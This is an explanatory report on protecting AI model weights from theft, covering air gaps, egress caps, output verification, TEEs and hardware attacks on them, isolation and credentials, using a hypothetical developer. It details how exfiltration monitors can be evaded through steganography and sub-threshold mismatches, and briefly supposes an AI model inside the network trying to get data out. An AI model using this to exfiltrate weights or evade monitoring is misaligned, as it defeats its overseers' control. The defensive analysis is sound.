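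The record is incomplete in other ways. Several frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them, and security companies receive no automatic reports from isolated machines. ESET knows three of the 17 only from leaked documents. It also counts only malware that passes information back to the attacker, so its total would exclude a program that crossed an air gap only to destroy something. All 17 frameworks targeted Windows, but this may only reflect what the targets used, so it does not show that AI developers are safe because their clusters mostly run Linux.

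### What the gap still achieves

An air gap makes attacks slower and harder to control. About half of the 17 frameworks could send information out but could not receive new instructions, so the attackers had to decide in advance which files to steal. The two-way frameworks mostly had a small set of commands, and each command had to wait until somebody carried a drive across, whereas an intruder on an ordinary network can read an error message and try again a second later.

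Model weights are also far larger than the documents that spies usually want. Copying Norwick's terabyte to a USB drive at 100 megabytes per second would take nearly three hours, which is long enough for a monitoring system or a colleague to notice. This delay is not a reliable defence, because a patient insider could divide the copying over many visits.

ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says an air gap gives extra protection but is "not a silver bullet" against outdated systems and poor habits. Isolation can make outdated systems more likely, because somebody has to bring each update in. Over 75 per cent of the frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or on programs that start automatically from a USB drive. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcut files over a decade, but an air-gapped computer without those updates stays vulnerable.

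The SL5 design requires disks for large transfers between enclaves, which makes couriers a routine part of work with the weights. This is a risk because every framework in ESET's review used removable media. An enclave runs only signed code, so it should ignore a hostile program on a disk, a protection that most of the victims probably lacked. Encryption protects the contents if a courier loses a disk. The developer still has to trust the software that reads the disk and the people who decide what goes on it.

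### Strong perimeters and zero trust

Cases like these support the view that organisations should stop treating the inside of a network as safe. Under "zero trust", systems check every request, wherever it comes from. When Norwick's researcher opens a file, the server checks her identity, her device and whether her job requires that file, and then grants access to that file alone. Working inside the building gives her no extra access. CISA and the NSA promote this approach in their guidance.

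Its advocates argue that a perimeter tends to fail all at once. The Australian Signals Directorate points to mobile and remote working, and to attackers who deceive staff to get straight onto the internal network. It wants every user, machine and service to identify itself to every other, and to have access only to what its duties require. There is reason to do this even behind an air gap, because some of the malware ESET reviewed could spread effectively from machine to machine once inside.

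The case for strong perimeters is that they have fewer parts to trust. Zero trust needs software that checks identities, issues credentials and applies policies across the whole organisation. An intruder who controls that software can approve their own requests, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that intruders often target the authentication server. A physical gap between networks has no password to steal and no software to exploit from another country. This is why both RAND's inference centres and the SL5 draft, which have to withstand attacks by the most capable states, start with physical separation.

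Much of the disagreement between supporters of network isolation and supporters of zero trust is about where they expect the attacker to be. An air gap protects better than identity checks against a foreign intelligence service trying thousands of network connections a day, but it does very little against an employee or AI model already working inside until they try to get something out. Developers of important models have to expect both kinds of attacker. The two approaches also overlap in practice, since CISA recommends dividing networks into smaller segments as one part of zero trust.

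The SL5 draft applies the same idea inside its air gap. AI chips in an enclave must authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on their host computers. They also encrypt this data, although the cables never leave the building. Srinivasan and Vasu's terminal likewise combines zero trust with one-way hardware.

At Norwick, identity checks and an air gap would catch different attacks. The hostile library runs on a genuine machine with valid credentials, so an identity check might well approve its requests, but an air gap would stop it from reaching its author. A thief at a desk inside the air gap, using the researcher's stolen password, would already be past the perimeter, but a check that also required her security key could stop him. Because an isolated network cannot use a cloud identity service, Norwick would have to run the servers for those checks inside the gap,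 and somebody would have to carry in their updates.

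## Limiting how much data can leave

Norwick's weight store has to send some data out every working day, if only progress figures and test answers, and an intruder could hide stolen data in any open channel. Limiting the outgoing volume only requires counting bytes, while a firewall or proxy has to recognise forbidden traffic to stop it.

Limiting outgoing data suits model weights because they are far larger than almost anything people legitimately need to send out. RAND assumes that leading models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. It also notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to all its weights. Norwick's researcher, for example, needs only answers and error figures, a few kilobytes at a time.

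### How long a theft would take

The shortest time in which a thief can copy a model out over the network is

t = S / (cB)

where S is the size of the model in bytes, B is the permitted outgoing rate in bytes per second, and c is the factor by which the thief can compress the model first. Norwick stores each parameter in eight bits. A thief who rounded each one to two bits would have c = 4, and a worse model that might still be worth stealing.

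| Permitted outgoing rate | Norwick's full model (1 TB) | Compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 MB/s | 2.9 days | 17 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 4 kB/s | 7.9 years | 2.0 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance continuously and that nobody notices. Ordinary work would normally take up part of the allowance, so a real theft should be slower.

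B must be the combined rate across all exits. If Norwick had 1,000 machines and limited each to 10 kB/s, the total would be 10 MB/s, and the full model could leave in about 28 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. It distinguishes this from leaks over days or weeks, which give security staff time to step in, and leaks over months or years, in which the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

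A developer can therefore calculate the limit from how long its model will stay valuable. Suppose Norwick expects rivals to catch up in two years and thinks a thief could compress the model fourfold. The limit is then B = S / (ct), or about 4 kB/s, which allows the entire weight store to send one 4,000-character answer per second. Both estimates are guesses, and if a thief could compress the model further, the same limit would protect it for less time.

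### Why public serving breaks the limit

Norwick's public serving systems hold the same weights and send out much more data. Suppose they produce a million tokens a second across all customers. A token is a word or part of a word and takes up about four bytes, so the systems send out 4 MB/s. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in under three days. A limit of 4 kB/s would let Norwick serve only a thousandth of its customers.

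A thief who controlled a serving machine could send the model's weights out in its answers to an accomplice posing as a customer. A simple filter would catch answers that were plainly strings of numbers, and a second language model could flag text that looks improbable. Rinberg and colleagues consider both filters easy to evade, because a thief can hide data in the word choices of fluent text, a technique called steganography. Hiding data this way is slower, but a limit on total volume cannot separate it from legitimate answers to customers.

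A limit of 4 kB/s is also too low for Norwick's daily release, which moves a signed one-terabyte model from the weight store to public serving. The transfer would take nearly eight years. Norwick would have to either make an exception to the limit, which an attacker could try to use, or send the model on an encrypted disk.

### The cap in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap how fast any data can leave a weight enclave. Even an intruder who controlled every server in the enclave could not exceed the cap. The draft leaves the rate to each developer, who should calculate it from the model's size and the attackers the developer expects. Developers should also monitor traffic for unusual patterns and hidden data, but the cap is meant to limit the loss if that monitoring fails.

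According to the draft, this approach assumes that the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where that is not true, the developer needs other controls. Norwick's public service does not meet this condition, because its answers add up to more than the size of the model every three days. The SL5 network has no public customers, so its designers can keep the cap low.

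Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work with limited bandwidth. A developer can put systems that need large amounts of data inside the enclave, so their traffic never reaches the boundary. It can also process results inside the enclave and send out only totals or the specific facts someone needs.

Another way to reduce outgoing data is to remove a model's "thinking tokens", the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Suppose Norwick's model typically writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer. At 4 kB/s, or 1,000 tokens a second, only one full response could leave every ten seconds or so. Without the reasoning, two answers could leave every second. Anyone who wants to check the reasoning for misbehaviour would then have to do it inside the enclave.

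The draft's most ambitious suggestion is for the protected model to send out only high-level plans for experiments. Less capable models elsewhere on the SL5 network would write the code and carry out the plans. This could save a great deal of bandwidth, but the developer would be giving much of the work to weaker models even though it had a better one.

A hard cap also affects honest users. If a fault flooded the boundary with error messages, it would use up the allowance and delay everyone's answers, and an administrator could not temporarily raise the limit.

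### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The controls limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. If a theft causes unusual bandwidth use, security systems can block the traffic.

In its fuller report on the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic described most of its new security controls as established practice, but called this one experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, so the limits of May 2025 were evidently not yet that low. This aim is more modest than the SL5 draft's because it relies on detecting the theft. The ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that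 specifically target the company, so a control that gives defenders time to detect a theft may be adequate against the attackers it does cover.

To set limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, and it reports that this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Norwick would probably see the same benefit, because it would have to learn what each connection normally carries before it could set a sensible limit.

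Limits on network traffic also need support from other controls. A list Anthropic published in February 2026 includes technical restrictions that prevent anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Without these restrictions, a thief might copy weights to another account with the same cloud provider, perhaps without crossing the boundary where the company measures traffic.

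In 2025, Anthropic described bandwidth limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case these become necessary. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), in May 2026 the company was sceptical after early discussions that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

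### Checking answers for hidden weights

If a developer cannot reduce the volume of its models' answers, it can try to reduce how much stolen data those answers could carry. Rinberg and colleagues designed a method for this that uses the predictability of language models.

A model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software then picks one using random-looking numbers derived from a starting value called the seed. The same model, question and seed should therefore produce the same answer. A thief who hides data in an answer has to replace some of the tokens that would otherwise appear.

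In the proposed system, a gateway records each question, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records and recalculates the answers with a trusted copy of the model. Security staff investigate any significant differences. The sample must be unpredictable, because a thief who knew which answers the server would check could hide stolen data in the rest.

Checking an answer takes much less computation than generating it. The verification server has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens in a single pass rather than one after another. It also needs to check only a small sample of messages. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day in 500 million two-kilobyte messages. If a thief used one message in a hundred to smuggle out data, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 of them.

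Repeating the same calculation does not always give the same answer, even when nobody has tampered with it. Computers round numbers during long calculations, so the result depends slightly on the order of the steps, which can change with how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one the software picks. In the experiments, this affected about 2 per cent of tokens.

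The verification server has to tolerate these near-ties, and a thief can exploit that tolerance. If two tokens are acceptable at some position, the choice between them can carry one bit of stolen data. A position with n acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ n bits, so a position with only one carries nothing. The sum of these limits over an answer is an upper bound on what a thief could leak without sending a token that the server would reject.

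Rinberg and colleagues calculated this ceiling for four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using answers to 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. A terabyte that could otherwise leave in about a day would take more than 200 days. On the same figures, a theft through Norwick's public service would take about 19 months, or nearly five months with fourfold compression.

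This limit was calculated rather than measured in an attempted theft, and few thieves would get close to it. The comparison also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because its baseline is a thief who fills every answer with raw data, which cruder filters might catch anyway. The paper is inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. A service producing a million tokens a second could have close to 10,000 false alarms a second at the first rate, but 100 at the second.

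The guarantee also holds only if the verification server and the logs are trustworthy and the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as a side channel or a stolen disk. The method does not cover a model whose intended behaviour includes revealing its own weights. Norwick would also have to guard another copy of the weights on the verification server, but that server needs to send out very little, so it could run almost entirely cut off from other systems.

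### When to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues sort tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, but leave open how a developer should combine these labels over many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four open models, it flagged at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers. It also missed every stream from a thief who could not see the seed, because the altered tokens counted only as suspicious. The low ceiling from 2025 therefore protects a developer only if someone also acts on an excess of suspicious tokens.

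Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose keeping a running score instead. It starts at one, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding does not easily explain, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. An honest server's score should not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating q doubles the overall risk of a false alarm to 1 per cent. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for treating a mismatch as hard to explain.

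In the tests, the score detected every stream from the thief without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who can reconstruct the seed is harder to catch because they can limit their changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur.

| Model | Hidden data, bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
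| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models have more mismatches that aren't caused by theft, which makes theft harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to conclude that this design causes the difference.

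At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who used every answer from Norwick's public service could send out less than 4 kB/s. That is about as slow as the strict limit on the weight store, so undetected leaks would be of little use for stealing a large model. Norwick would produce 250 answers in a fraction of a second, and longer monitoring might catch some of the slow leaks. It would not catch a thief who kept mismatches below the estimated honest rate, because the score would then not tend to rise. Norwick would also need to repeat the calibration whenever its software or its customers' questions changed.

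By October 2026 Anthropic was running a related prototype on its production systems to check whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic had also started signing all internal token traffic, which caught one rare and harmless fault. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both research papers, but Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the prototype a different purpose, which is to detect attackers who modify a model after training. The prototype is therefore not evidence of how much weight data could still leak.

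### What a limit on volume cannot protect

A secret as small as an encryption key can leave within almost any data limit, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to decrypt it. Even if checking answers cuts the leak to 0.03 bits per token, a 32-byte key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen ordinary answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such rates do not protect small secrets.

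Research ideas can leave in somebody's memory, where no network limit applies.

A limit on outgoing data protects small models much less than large ones. At 4 kB/s, a model with three billion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in under nine days. For the theft to take two years even after fourfold compression, Norwick would have to lower the limit to about 12 bytes a second, which is too low for ordinary work.

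A cap also does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation on the model's answers. It limits how many answers can leave but not how useful they are. Even 4 kB/s adds up to about 30 billion tokens a year, which the public service sends out in under nine hours. Recalculating the answers would reveal nothing wrong, because the model did produce them. Norwick can restrict how much each customer may ask, but a rival can open many accounts.

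## Isolating programs that share machines

A limit on outgoing data applies at the edge of a zone, so it doesn't separate the dozens of programs that may run on a single server inside. Suppose a server in Norwick's research cluster runs an experiment that an AI agent wrote and also signs training code for the weight store. If the experiment can read the signing key, it can approve its own changes to that code. A firewall would not detect the theft, because it happens inside one machine.

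### From processes to separate machines

The weakest separation is between ordinary processes, the running programs on one computer. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory and decides which files it may open. Processes share nearly everything else, often including a user account. If the experiment and the signing service run under the same account, the experiment may be able to open the key file without exploiting any flaw.

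A container packages a program with the files it needs and hides the rest of the machine from it. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, which they depend on for everything from opening a file to sending a message. Linux, which most servers run, accepts several hundred kinds of request. A flaw in how it handles any one of them could let a program in one container take over the kernel, and with it every other container on the machine. A careless setting can do the same damage, for example if an administrator gives a container access to the host's folders.

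A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the real machine among several virtual machines. If the experiment takes over its virtual machine's kernel, it still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in the simulated disks and network cards, to reach the signing service. The hypervisor accepts far fewer kinds of request than a full kernel, so it has fewer places for such a flaw.

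A micro virtual machine keeps the hypervisor but drops most of the simulated devices. Dropping them removes code that an attacker might exploit and lets the machine start in a fraction of a second, so an organisation can create a new one for each task and delete it afterwards. This suits AI agents, which run many short programs that nobody has read. OpenAI has moved to virtual-machine sandboxes.

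Virtual machines on one server share its processor and compete for its caches (small, fast memories), so a program can sometimes infer what another virtual machine is doing from how long its own operations take. Separate physical machines remove this leak. The US catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues build on also rates hardware separation as stronger than software separation. But separate machines usually still share a network and a management system.

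| Method | What the programs still share | What one flaw in the shared part exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Kernel, files, network, often a user account | Every program on the machine |
| Containers | Kernel | Every container on the machine |
| Virtual machines | Hypervisor, simulated devices, processor | Every virtual machine on the server |
| Micro virtual machines | Hypervisor, a few simulated devices, processor | The same, but with less code in which a flaw could occur |
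| Separate physical machines | Network, storage, management systems | Whatever those systems can reach |

Stronger separation needs more hardware. Each virtual machine uses memory for its own kernel, and a dedicated server sits idle whenever its one job isn't running. Organisations therefore combine methods. If Norwick runs 50 tasks in 50 containers on one server, exploiting a kernel flaw from one container exposes the other 49. If it spreads the containers across ten virtual machines, with five in each, the same attack exposes four others.

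The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance for organisations that run models developed elsewhere, recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, without preferring either. A container seems adequate for code that staff have reviewed and signed. It is a weak barrier for code from an AI agent or an unknown person, because then only the kernel protects other programs on the machine. No isolation method stops a program from misusing access it legitimately holds, so an experiment that needs a password for the weight store can misuse it just as easily from inside a virtual machine.

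### Shared accelerators

AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). An accelerator plugs into an ordinary host computer, where software called a driver sends it work. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel and handles requests from every job that uses the chip.

A container that needs a GPU is less well isolated because it has to use the host's driver and relies on extra software with high privileges on the host to connect it to that driver. A flaw in the driver or this software can give a hostile container control of the whole host. A service that hosts customers' own models is especially exposed because customers choose what to upload, and a model file can carry malicious code. The NSA advises organisations to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before running them anywhere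 else.

Norwick can avoid sharing a driver by giving one virtual machine sole use of a GPU. The driver then runs inside that virtual machine, so a flaw in the driver exposes much less. The operator still has to clear the GPU's memory and check its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) before another job uses it.

Several jobs can also use one GPU at once. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a chip into partitions, each with its own share of memory and processing power. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's chips, cites research that found weaknesses in the isolation between partitions, leaks through shared caches, and ways to inject code. These attacks typically require the attacker and the victim to share an environment with direct access to the GPU, so running a job alone on a chip avoids most of them.

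Norwick's large model would not share chips anyway, because its weights would fill at least six of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each. Sharing makes more sense for small research experiments, each of which would leave most of a chip unused if it ran alone. Large models are also exposed through the fast links their chips use to constantly exchange intermediate results. If two customers each rent half of an eight-chip server, the settings of the switch between the chips may be the only thing separating their traffic.

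Separating customers from each other does not protect them from whoever operates the machine. On small devices whose processor and accelerator share memory, *Tessera* (2026) shows that software with full privileges could read every weight of three small models without exploiting any flaw. Data-centre accelerators usually have their own memory, but the weights pass through the host's memory to reach it. This matters to AI developers because, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, they run models for customers on rented accelerators and in shared data centres, and the same weights stay in place for millions of requests.

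### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that the machine's operating system cannot read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. A customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider with the data, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

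Suppose Norwick rents eight GPUs from a cloud provider for its public service and stores its encrypted weights there. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a combination of Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs that would work roughly as follows:

1. The processor starts a "confidential" virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.
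2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that leads back to Intel. The GPUs produce a similar report about their own state. This is attestation.
3. Norwick's key server, on Norwick's own premises, compares both reports with the values it expects. Only if they match does it send the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPUs, and the GPUs decrypt them on arrival. Data travelling between the GPUs is also encrypted.
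5. A customer's question arrives encrypted. The GPUs calculate the answer, and the virtual machine encrypts it before it leaves.

The provider's administrators can see encrypted traffic and restart the machine, but they should be unable to read the weights or the question. They can still refuse to run the service, because a TEE does not protect availability.

Attestation identifies the software that started. If that software has a flaw, or Norwick has given it permission to send weights out, the TEE will still protect a program that leaks. Norwick therefore has to review the software before adding its fingerprint to the list of expected values, and repeat this after every update.

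Thiergart and colleagues want a shorter data path for the SL5 weight enclave, in which only the accelerator decrypts the data. The accelerator would block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything and restore access only after encrypting the results, so the host processor could never read the decrypted data. This design would also protect a developer that owns its machines from its own administrators.

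In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked this kind of protection, known as confidential computing, fourth in importance among AI security measures. OpenAI is working on it with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. However, *AI Security Priorities* describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Attestation reports from different manufacturers have no common format, and security staff have to investigate incidents without looking inside the protected area. Gekker and colleagues also note that most work covers running models, although training involves equally sensitive material.

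### What the protection costs

In published measurements, protection reduces a system's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. The percentages below compare each protected system with the same system without protection.

| Accelerators and work | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
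| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which tested an older Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. The paper reports larger gaps, 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because it divides by the lower output of the protected system. Those percentages are the extra capacity a service would need to keep its output unchanged. With protection on, the larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests, so a test under light load would underestimate the number of machines required.

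Asad and Grunseid measured the B200 results and traced most of the slowdown to two causes. The first is that every instruction between the host and the GPU travels over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In their simplified model of text generation, each step needed about 181 instructions, and protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the instructions and sent them as one bundle, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

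The 34 to 39 per cent loss also comes from host communication. Standard software copies each token back to the host while the GPU starts on the next. In protected mode, the GPU had to wait for each copy to finish. Modifying the software to copy tokens in a separate worker removed almost all of this loss, although the worst case, with long questions and answers, still lost 6.5 per cent.

The second cause is encryption on the links between GPUs, which reduced their bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent. Better software can reduce the traffic but cannot eliminate the overhead of encrypting it. This explains why training, which exchanges a lot of data between chips, slows down more than a well-configured public service. If training ran 10 to 13 per cent slower, a 90-day run would take 100 days or slightly more. That estimate is optimistic for a large run because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server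 and expect protected traffic between servers to be harder to handle.

Loading a model is also slower. In one test, data moved from host to GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. If Norwick split its terabyte evenly over eight GPUs that loaded in parallel, loading would take about 36 seconds instead of two or three, which hardly matters for a service that then runs for weeks. Engineers also lose precise timers and detailed performance tracing, which Nvidia disables in protected mode because both could leak information.

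These figures need some caution. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, and their best results depend on modified software. Wang and colleagues tested without the modifications and did not investigate what caused the slowdown, so we don't know how much of it better software would remove. Neither team tested whether the protection works. If it does work, the B200 results suggest that Norwick could use it for its public service with a few per cent more hardware, provided its engineers configured it well.

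### Attackers with access to the hardware

A processor's encrypted memory is in separate chips, connected by wires outside the protected area. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic on those wires. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device it requires can be built from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) link their work to the recent shift of trusted execution environments (TEEs) from small enclaves on PC hardware to whole virtual machines on server processors, which also changed the underlying design.

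The memory traffic is encrypted, but predictable data produces recognisable patterns. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that researchers could build a dictionary matching encrypted values to their contents. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extends WireTap to current servers.

The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including keys for attestation. According to SecurityWeek (2025), an attacker can use those attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU protection too. Norwick's key server relies entirely on the signed reports, so an attacker who could forge them might cause it to send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine. The attacker could extract the signing key from their own server, so guards at the cloud provider's data centre would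 not prevent this. Norwick could reduce the risk by also checking that each report comes from a specific machine it knows.

Neither manufacturer treats this as a fault it should fix. Intel's notice keeps such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly worries about the provider's other customers. But it leaves a serious gap for a developer defending against states, whose spies can take jobs in data centres. Even the weakest attackers on RAND's scale could afford the parts, though few amateurs would have the skill or physical access to carry out the attack.

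*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that needs no physical access. It compromises the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips, bypasses the controls on that processor's most sensitive storage, and extracts the secret seed behind the chips' attestation keys. Anyone with the seed can derive signing keys for different firmware versions, so a vulnerable machine could falsely report that it has the latest updates. The attack targets one generation of processor, but it undermines the usual advice to check the version number in an attestation report.

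A compromised processor is a greater problem because the GPU depends on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the confidential virtual machine as having full privileges to configure the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues criticize Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, because its memory isolation and code checks rely on the processor's TEE. The SL5 draft instead calls for an accelerator that protects itself even when the host is hostile.

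Thiergart and colleagues point to a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator controls its own memory and verifies the order of its tasks, so that a hostile host cannot combine permitted operations to leak data. They also want chips that detect tampering and might respond by erasing their secrets, and they want developers to test a sample of each delivery before accepting it. Such features take years to design, so developers that want them by 2028 or 2029 have to influence manufacturers' designs well in advance. They leave open in their draft whether suitable chips will be available in time.

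### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical proposal, the secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store a model's weights and do all computation with them internally. It would accept a question and return an answer, but it would have no command for reading the weights. It resembles a hardware security module, which holds an encryption key and uses it on request without releasing it. The NSA already recommends hardware security modules for storing the keys to encrypted weights.

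Even an advanced TEE relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them might expose the weights. The secure weight module would have no operating system, hypervisor, driver or general-purpose instructions. Its simplicity might also let engineers prove important security properties mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

Gekker and colleagues outline a design that stores the weights in memory that can be written only once. Questions, intermediate results and answers use a separate memory, and fixed circuits between the two prevent the weights from leaking. An independent monitor allows the device to perform only approved operations.

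Building this is much harder than building a hardware security module, because the case has to contain something close to a full GPU. The module's answers could also reveal information about the model. Decades of cryptographic research support the claim that a hardware security module can use a key without revealing it, but nothing comparable exists for AI models. To limit what its answers reveal, the module might have to return less detail about token probabilities, hide the model's reasoning or add random noise, and each of these could make it less useful to honest customers.

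The module is still a proposal. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that resistance to tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they consider the complete device "likely several years away" from production. They suggest a target of less than 10 per cent performance loss, which nobody has yet demonstrated at this level of security.

Even a perfect module would not protect a model throughout its life. Training changes the weights constantly, so write-once memory cannot hold them during a training run, and Norwick would still need its weight store. Distillation would also remain possible. RAND's inference data centres may be ready sooner, but they also need detailed design and prototypes.

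## Separating people, credentials and stages of work

Every network boundary has to let some people and programs through. The machines behind it identify them by the passwords, keys and tokens tied to their accounts. Anyone who presents a valid credential gets the access that comes with it, so the boundary's protection depends on the security of the accounts that can cross it.

Suppose a Norwick administrator uses the same password for office email and for the system that manages the weight store. An intruder steals it with a fake login page. The firewall has to permit administrators' connections to the store, so it also permits the intruder's. The shared password effectively removes the separation between the office and the store, even though they are still separate network zones.

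Programs have accounts too. If a backup program uses one key to copy files from both the research cluster and the weight store, that key joins the two zones in the same way. Nobody has to type it, so it can go unchanged for years. Leading developers can have this problem too, as OpenAI did with a shared credential in its research environment.

### Separate accounts and short-lived credentials

An administrator who also reads email needs two accounts, one for office work and one for the weight store. The second account adds little protection if she uses it from the same laptop, because malware on it can record her password or take over her session. Norwick therefore gives her a second computer without email or a web browser, and the store accepts administrator logins only from such machines.

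If 40 administrators used ordinary laptops, each with a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of compromise, the chance of at least one being compromised would be about 4 per cent a year. Dedicated workstations remove most of that risk, though somebody still has to install and update them safely. Norwick can also give fewer people access. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* call for restricting sensitive data by clearance level, so an administrator's job title alone would not be enough for access to that data.

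Norwick can give programs credentials that expire. When a training run starts, a central service checks that somebody has approved the job and gives it a token, a signed file that states what the job may do and for how long. The token might allow the job to read one dataset and write to one checkpoint folder for an hour, with renewals while the job runs. If a copy of the token ends up in an error log, whoever finds it the next day cannot use it.

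Expiry does not stop an intruder who acts within the hour, or one who controls the machine and receives each renewed token. It also makes the issuing service very important, because other machines accept tokens based on that service's signature. Anyone who steals the signing key can make tokens for any account it covers.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft key in this way to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts. The review describes the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, as affiliated with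 the Chinese state.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still active.

The key should not have opened business or government email. Microsoft managed its consumer and business signing keys in separate systems, but it had begun listing them in one place without adequately updating the software that told them apart. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

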